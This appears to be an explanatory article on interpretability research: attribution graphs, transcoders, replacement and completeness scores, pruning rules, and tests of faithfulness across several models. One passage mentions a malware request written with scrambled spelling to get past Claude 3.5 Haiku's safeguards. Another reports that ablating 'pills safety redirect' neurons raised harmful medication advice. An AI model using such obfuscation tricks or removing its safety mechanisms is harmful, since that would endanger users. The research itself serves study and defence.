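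Mistaken labels don't affect the scores either. While studying addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers at first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5. It actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, an earlier step in the calculation. Correcting the label changes the explanation but not the graph's scores. The researchers could catch the mistake because they could test the feature on every two-digit addition problem. They would have no comparable list of all the cases for a feature related to refusals.

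The frozen attention patterns are a larger gap, because a graph has no error node for the unexplained part of how the model chooses where to attend. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from features for the word "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the output. It doesn't show why the model attended to the earlier "Sally". Researchers had already explained this in simpler models, where certain attention heads, called induction heads, attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which here is "Aunt".

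Those simpler models have only attention layers, so there are no MLPs to reconstruct and their attribution graphs contain no error nodes. Both scores would therefore be exactly 1, even on the "Aunt Sally" prompt, where the graph leaves out the entire mechanism.

The same problem appears in a multiple-choice question, where the mechanism isn't known in advance. Asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, the model answers B. According to the graph, this answer comes from a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers later found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. They suspect that attention uses such features to find the right letter, but they call this largely conjecture.

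### Agreement under perturbation

Even if the features were interpretable and attention were understood, a high score wouldn't establish that the original model uses the mechanism in the graph. A transcoder could reconstruct every MLP output perfectly on its training data and still have learned a function that differs from the MLP's on unfamiliar inputs. On prompts from the training data, it would make no error, so both scores would be 1.

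To test mechanistic faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer model and its local replacement model in the same way. They made three kinds of change at a single token position: altering an earlier feature, adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, and adding a random direction. They held attention patterns fixed in both models. At each later layer, they subtracted the undisturbed activations from the disturbed ones to isolate the effect of the change, then compared the effects in the two models.

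One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. For the largest CLT, the similarity ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.8 depending on the layer and the kind of change. Over later layers, the effects gradually drifted apart in direction, but their sizes could diverge catastrophically. The researchers suspect that freezing the normalization denominators is partly responsible, because it prevents the copy from rescaling a disturbance as the original model does.

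Faithfulness did not improve as the two scores rose. Larger CLTs have higher replacement and completeness scores, but they were no more faithful in direction, and may have been slightly less so, and their errors in size were worse. Per-layer transcoders have much lower replacement scores, but their cosine similarities were similar to those of CLTs. Their squared error was smaller one layer after the change, though in the largest versions it then grew slightly faster. This is the best evidence against treating a rise in either score as a sign that the graph is closer to the model's real mechanism.

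Many interventions in the same paper succeeded, such as those on the acronym graph, but they were a much coarser test and can be consistent with these results. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, often by large amounts, and checked whether other groups moved in the expected direction. They also tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. A graph can pass that test and still be wrong about how much one feature affects another several layers later.

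The full replacement model matches the original model's next token 50% of the time. This is a harder test than the two scores, which only measure how much the error nodes contributed, because the full replacement model runs without error nodes. It also recomputes its own attention patterns, and its later features receive inputs unlike any in their training data, so one bad reconstruction can make the final token wrong. A replacement score of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that the features alone would produce the right token 61% of the time.

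### The scores as guides

Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to track improvements in transcoders and to flag prompts on which the method works badly, but don't present them as quantities to maximize. For tracking improvements, the scores have an advantage over reconstruction error, which counts a mistake equally whether or not it affects the output. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, one type of sparse autoencoder had the highest replacement and completeness scores on 300 held-out conversations, even though its reconstruction error was slightly higher than the standard type's (0.167 against 0.162).

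The problems above matter less for the second purpose, because a low score is easier to interpret than a high one. Hanna and colleagues also warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware that searches for passwords, written with scrambled spelling and capitals to get past the model's safeguards. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its reply. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated those features. The transcoder's training data had included little text like this. A researcher who saw a low replacement score on such a prompt would be right not to look for the cause of the refusal in that graph.

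## Use and testing on other models, May 2025 to late 2026

Ameisen and colleagues made their graphs for models that only Anthropic could inspect. On May 29, 2025, the company released circuit-tracer, which lets anyone make such graphs for models with public weights. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it in the company's fellows program, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. The first release covered Gemma-2-2B from Google and Llama-3.2-1B from Meta. By November, Hanna and colleagues had extended it to models of up to 14 billion parameters. Earlier open-source tools had only handled models of up to 2 billion.

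Much of the later testing used one prompt, "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Gemma-2-2B graph for this prompt. In the graph, Texas features feed into features for saying "Austin", and other paths run directly from Dallas to Austin. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) tested the Texas features and the "capital" features by suppressing each group in turn. Without the Texas features, the model answered Albany, the capital of New York, and without the "capital" features, it answered Texas.

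### Comparing transcoders by replacement score

*The Circuits Research Landscape* was a joint report by researchers at Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Four teams divided the work on eleven types of transcoder, which they compared by replacement score. Their main test model was GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They trained each transcoder on 100 million tokens, scored unpruned graphs for 260 prompts, and plotted the score against L0, the average number of features active per token.

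Lindsey and colleagues gave the per-layer transcoders four times as many features as the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to roughly match their parameter counts, since a CLT feature in a 12-layer model needs 6.5 decoder vectors on average. CLTs still generally scored higher at the same L0 on both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, though the per-layer results were "not dramatically worse". Shorter paths may explain part of the difference, as with the 18-layer model.

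The teams also tried to get the benefit of a CLT more cheaply with skip connections. A skip transcoder adds a plain linear map from the MLP's input to its output, with no sparsity penalty:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

In a skip transcoder, a feature's output can pass through the skip maps of later layers, much as a CLT feature contributes to several layers directly. Skip connections reduced reconstruction error at a given L0, but at a given reconstruction error, skip transcoders had lower replacement scores. On GPT-2 they generally did worse overall unless very few features were active. On Llama they did better than ordinary per-layer transcoders but worse than CLTs.

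The difference arises because the input $x$ contains the errors of earlier transcoders as well as the contributions of earlier features. Everything that $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ predicts correctly lowers the reconstruction error, including the part that comes from earlier errors. In the replacement score, that part counts as influence from error nodes, and the skip connection gives those errors another route to the output. Within a single type of transcoder, lower reconstruction error was closely associated with a higher replacement score, but the relation differed between types.

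The researchers fine-tuned a skip transcoder for GPT-2 to make the full replacement model, which has no error nodes, match the original model's output probabilities. The KL divergence between the two improved from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. Unexplained variance barely changed (0.226 to 0.23). The team dropped the approach.

The drop is small, and the researchers note that weighting the training goals differently might have avoided it. Still, the replacement model became clearly better at predicting the original model's output while its score got slightly worse. This doesn't show which measure was right, because transcoders trained together on the final output can learn to compensate for one another's mistakes, which improves the output without making any single step more accurate.

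### How much to leave to pruning

A researcher who wants a small graph can train a very sparse transcoder or prune the graph of a less sparse one. Lindsey and colleagues compared these methods by pruning graphs from transcoders with different L0 values (the average number of active features per token) at a range of thresholds. Combining the two methods gave a higher replacement score than either alone for the same final graph size. They estimate that L0 in training should be 5 to 10 times the number of features per token wanted in the pruned graph.

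Lindsey and colleagues scored the pruned graphs using a different rule from the one in the March 2025 paper, which counts each discarded node as error. When they removed a feature, they added its output to the error node at the same layer and position, then took absolute values and normalized. Because the outputs are added first, contributions with opposite signs can cancel, though Lindsey and colleagues don't discuss this effect.

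Suppose a target receives 6 from the features that remain, 3 from an error node and −2 from a feature that pruning removes. Under the March rule, the unexplained input is 3 + 2 = 5 out of 11, or 45%. Under the August rule, the error node contributes 3 − 2 = 1, so the unexplained share is 1 out of 7, or 14%. The effect grows with the number of removed features. A hundred features with weights of magnitude 0.1 and random signs add up to 10 if counted separately, but typically to about 1 if merged.

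Merging never increases the unexplained share of a target's input, so the normalized weights of the surviving edges rise or stay the same. The replacement score is a sum of products of those weights, so it is always at least as high under the August rule as under the March rule.

Merging makes sense in this comparison because a transcoder that had never learned the removed features, but was otherwise identical, would have exactly the merged vector as its reconstruction error. The rule therefore treats a feature lost to pruning the same way as one that training never produced. But a pruned score from August 2025 isn't comparable with one from March.

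The joint report also describes a failure that neither rule would detect, in which a transcoder gets the right output on every prompt but breaks up a structure that exists only across many prompts. For example, other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs for addition show "lookup table" features, each active for some combination of inputs.

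### Scores for a hand-picked subgraph

Neuronpedia's subgraph scores count every unselected node as error, so unlike whole-graph scores, they depend on the user's selection as well as on the transcoder.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) reported replacement and completeness scores for five prompts on Gemma-2-2B. The method selects high-influence features, measures their activations on variations of the prompt written by another language model, and groups features that respond similarly.

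| Prompt | Completeness, whole graph | Completeness, subgraph | Replacement, whole graph | Replacement, subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, Dallas | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Capital, Oakland | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Michael Jordan's sport | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Opposite of "small" | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Diaphragm muscle | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

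For Dallas, the subgraph does not trace 43% of the influence back to the prompt. The transcoder accounts for 28 percentage points of that, and the selection accounts for the other 15.

Birardi takes the small drop in completeness to mean that the subgraphs are largely self-contained, and calls the larger drop in replacement a deliberate trade-off for readability. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because completeness measures errors per step and replacement measures them over a whole path. The average unexplained share rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for completeness and from 0.30 to 0.46 for replacement, so the proportional increase was larger for completeness.

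### Subgraph scores and interventions

The 2025 version had no intervention tests, but a 2026 revision by Birardi and Gonçalo Paulo added thousands, called "entity swaps". For example, Gemma normally completes a prompt about the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne with "Indianapolis". When the researchers suppressed the groups for Indiana and its capital and amplified the corresponding groups for Minnesota, Gemma produced the start of "Saint Paul". They left attention free to change. A swap counted as a success if the new answer appeared anywhere in the continuation.

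As a control, they intervened on random sets of features. Each random set had as many features as the labeled set, spread the same way over the layers, and none came from a labeled group. Across 2,450 pairs of US states, swapping all the labeled groups succeeded about 31% of the time at the default strength, compared with 0.2% for the random sets.

In three of the four subject areas, the control's random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled features did, but they didn't steer the model toward the new answer. The common test of checking only whether the original answer becomes less likely is therefore weak evidence for a graph. Getting a particular different answer is stronger evidence because it is much less likely to happen by accident.

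The revision compares two subgraphs for the Dallas prompt. The automatic one had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, while the hand-labeled selection mentioned earlier had scores of 0.70 and 0.30. The automatic subgraph redirected the model to the right capital in 40 of 49 swaps, and the hand-labeled selection did so in 38. Random features redirected it in none, and the features with the most influence in the graph redirected it in 6.

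The subgraph with the much higher replacement score gave almost the same intervention results as the other. This compares the scores directly with behavior, though one prompt and two subgraphs are too few to rule out a relation.

The poor result for high-influence features is relevant to pruning, which ranks nodes in the same way. The ranking may still be right, since the features that explain an answer need not be the best ones for changing it. Every path starts at the prompt, so features that recognize the city can have a lot of influence. But swapping the city features alone succeeded for 8% of state pairs, compared with 24% for the state features. Adding the city features to a swap of state and capital features lowered the success rate from 44% to 31%.

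### Neurons instead of features

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drew graphs of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the model's own MLP neurons as nodes. Neurons leave no reconstruction error, so the replacement and completeness scores could only measure what pruning removes. The work builds on the team's earlier finding that neuron circuits can be about as small as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, whereas the 2024 experiments by Marks and colleagues had needed many times more neurons than features.

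ADAG prunes by a fixed cutoff. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the summed top five logits, and keeps the neuron if the result exceeds 0.5% of that sum. ADAG computes the gradient through a linearized copy of the model and keeps its sign, so an exciting path and an inhibiting path from the same neuron can cancel, whereas influence would add their magnitudes. The fixed cutoff can also remove computation spread across many neurons. If 500 neurons each supplied 0.2% of the target, ADAG would drop all of them, while a cumulative threshold of 80% would keep 400.

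Arora and colleagues grouped the surviving neurons automatically and tested the groups by changing their activations. On the Dallas prompt, switching off a group labeled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most groups had little effect when switched off alone, so it is less likely that just any intervention of this size would have had the same effect.

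They also studied a prompt that sometimes gets the model to tell a user to take five leftover pills at once. Without intervention, 28% of its answers contained harmful advice. Switching off 13 neurons in a group labeled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, though the share of incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21%.

### Adding attention

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the gap left by frozen attention patterns. How strongly one position attends to another depends on the dot product of two vectors, a query from the first position and a key from the second. Each is a linear function of its residual stream. Leaving aside normalization and position information, the product therefore splits into a sum over pairs of features:

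$$q^\top k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\; d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_j$$

Here $a_i$ and $d_i$ are the activation and decoder vector of a feature at the query position, and $a_j$ and $d_j$ are those of a feature at the key position. A large term means that this pair of features helped direct attention from the query position to the key position.

In 2026, the research group OpenMOSS replaced attention layers as well as MLPs with sparse units and called the result a complete replacement model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia supports attribution graphs from such a model for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The graphs have a new type of node for attention features, and selecting one shows which individual features and pairs of features made it attend where it did.

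This changes what the scores would measure. An approximate copy of an attention layer adds its own reconstruction errors, so a graph that includes these errors could have a lower replacement score than an MLP-only graph while explaining more of the computation. The pairs are also hard to fit into the influence matrix, because each edge has only one source. Including them would require a rule for dividing a pair's influence between its two features.

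### Image-generation models

*DifFRACT* applies the pruning procedure to FLUX.1, a model that turns random noise into an image over several steps. Each graph explains how strongly one internal feature activates at one step, not the whole image. With the usual thresholds, pruning reduces the nodes by a factor of 2.4 and the edges by a factor of 10, far less than in language models. One reason is that the researchers merge each feature's copies at different positions before pruning, which cuts the nodes about tenfold for features in the image stream.

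They also directly measured how much of a target's input the pruned graph accounts for. For image features, 46% of the input came from features, 30% from error nodes and 12% from the model's inputs. Thresholds and pruning removed the rest. For features that process the text prompt, 84% of the input came from features.

The interventions were on the image model itself, with a transcoder in place of only the MLP that contained the altered feature. In one experiment, FLUX often ignored requests for unusual colors, such as a white stop sign. The researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three others and varied only how they chose those three. Someone who didn't know which method had produced each image labeled the results:

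| Choice of the other three features | Requested color | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Picked from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage over simple co-activation in getting the color right wasn't statistically significant, but the graph's features destroyed the object less often. This is a fairer test than comparing four features with one, and it shows a modest gain in precision from using the graph. The researchers picked the three features by hand from one graph, so the result doesn't show that the influence ranking alone would have found them.

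### Subgraphs that outperform the model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give a reason to distrust small subgraphs that reproduce a model's answer. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into many simple pieces, called subcomponents, and searched for the few that a given prediction needs. They adjusted a mask, a set of numbers controlling how far each subcomponent is switched on, to keep the right answer likely with as few subcomponents as possible.

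On "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers pruned in two ways. Plain pruning only required the answer to survive when everything outside the subgraph was masked as the search had specified. Adversarial pruning also required it to survive when an optimizer partly restored the discarded subcomponents in whatever combination did the most damage. They then tested both subgraphs under both conditions:

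| Subgraph | Subcomponents | Probability of "her", plain mask | Probability of "her", adversarial mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| From plain pruning | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| From adversarial pruning | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Six subcomponents outperform the full model, and they form two pathways, one carrying "female" from "princess" and the other responding to the verb. But they look sufficient only because the mask also removed subcomponents that favor other words. Something in the full model has to counteract those, and the small graph leaves it out. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore take the small graph's better performance as a sign that it is unfaithful.

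Another prompt required closing an angle bracket. Removing a set of layer-1 attention subcomponents from the full model cut the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. The pruned graph predicted this effect under adversarial masking, where the same removal cut the probability to 0.021, but not under the plain mask, where the probability stayed near 1.

The researchers expect the problem wherever people find subgraphs by masking without an adversary. It applies only partly to pruning attribution graphs. Ranking nodes by influence doesn't search for a subgraph that gives the right answer, so nothing rewards removing nodes that favor other answers. The ranking also uses absolute values, so a node that works against the answer ranks as high as an equally strong one that supports it.

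However, influence-based pruning doesn't check whether the discarded nodes matter in combination. Many of their effects may cancel in the unpruned graph, which includes them at their recorded activations. If an experiment disturbs only some of them, their effects may no longer cancel, and a surviving feature could cross its activation threshold. The March scoring rule partly accounts for this by counting every discarded edge at full strength. The discarded share of a feature's input is therefore the most that removing any combination of those edges could directly change that input, as a fraction of its total absolute input. The August rule gives no such limit because it lets opposite signs cancel first.
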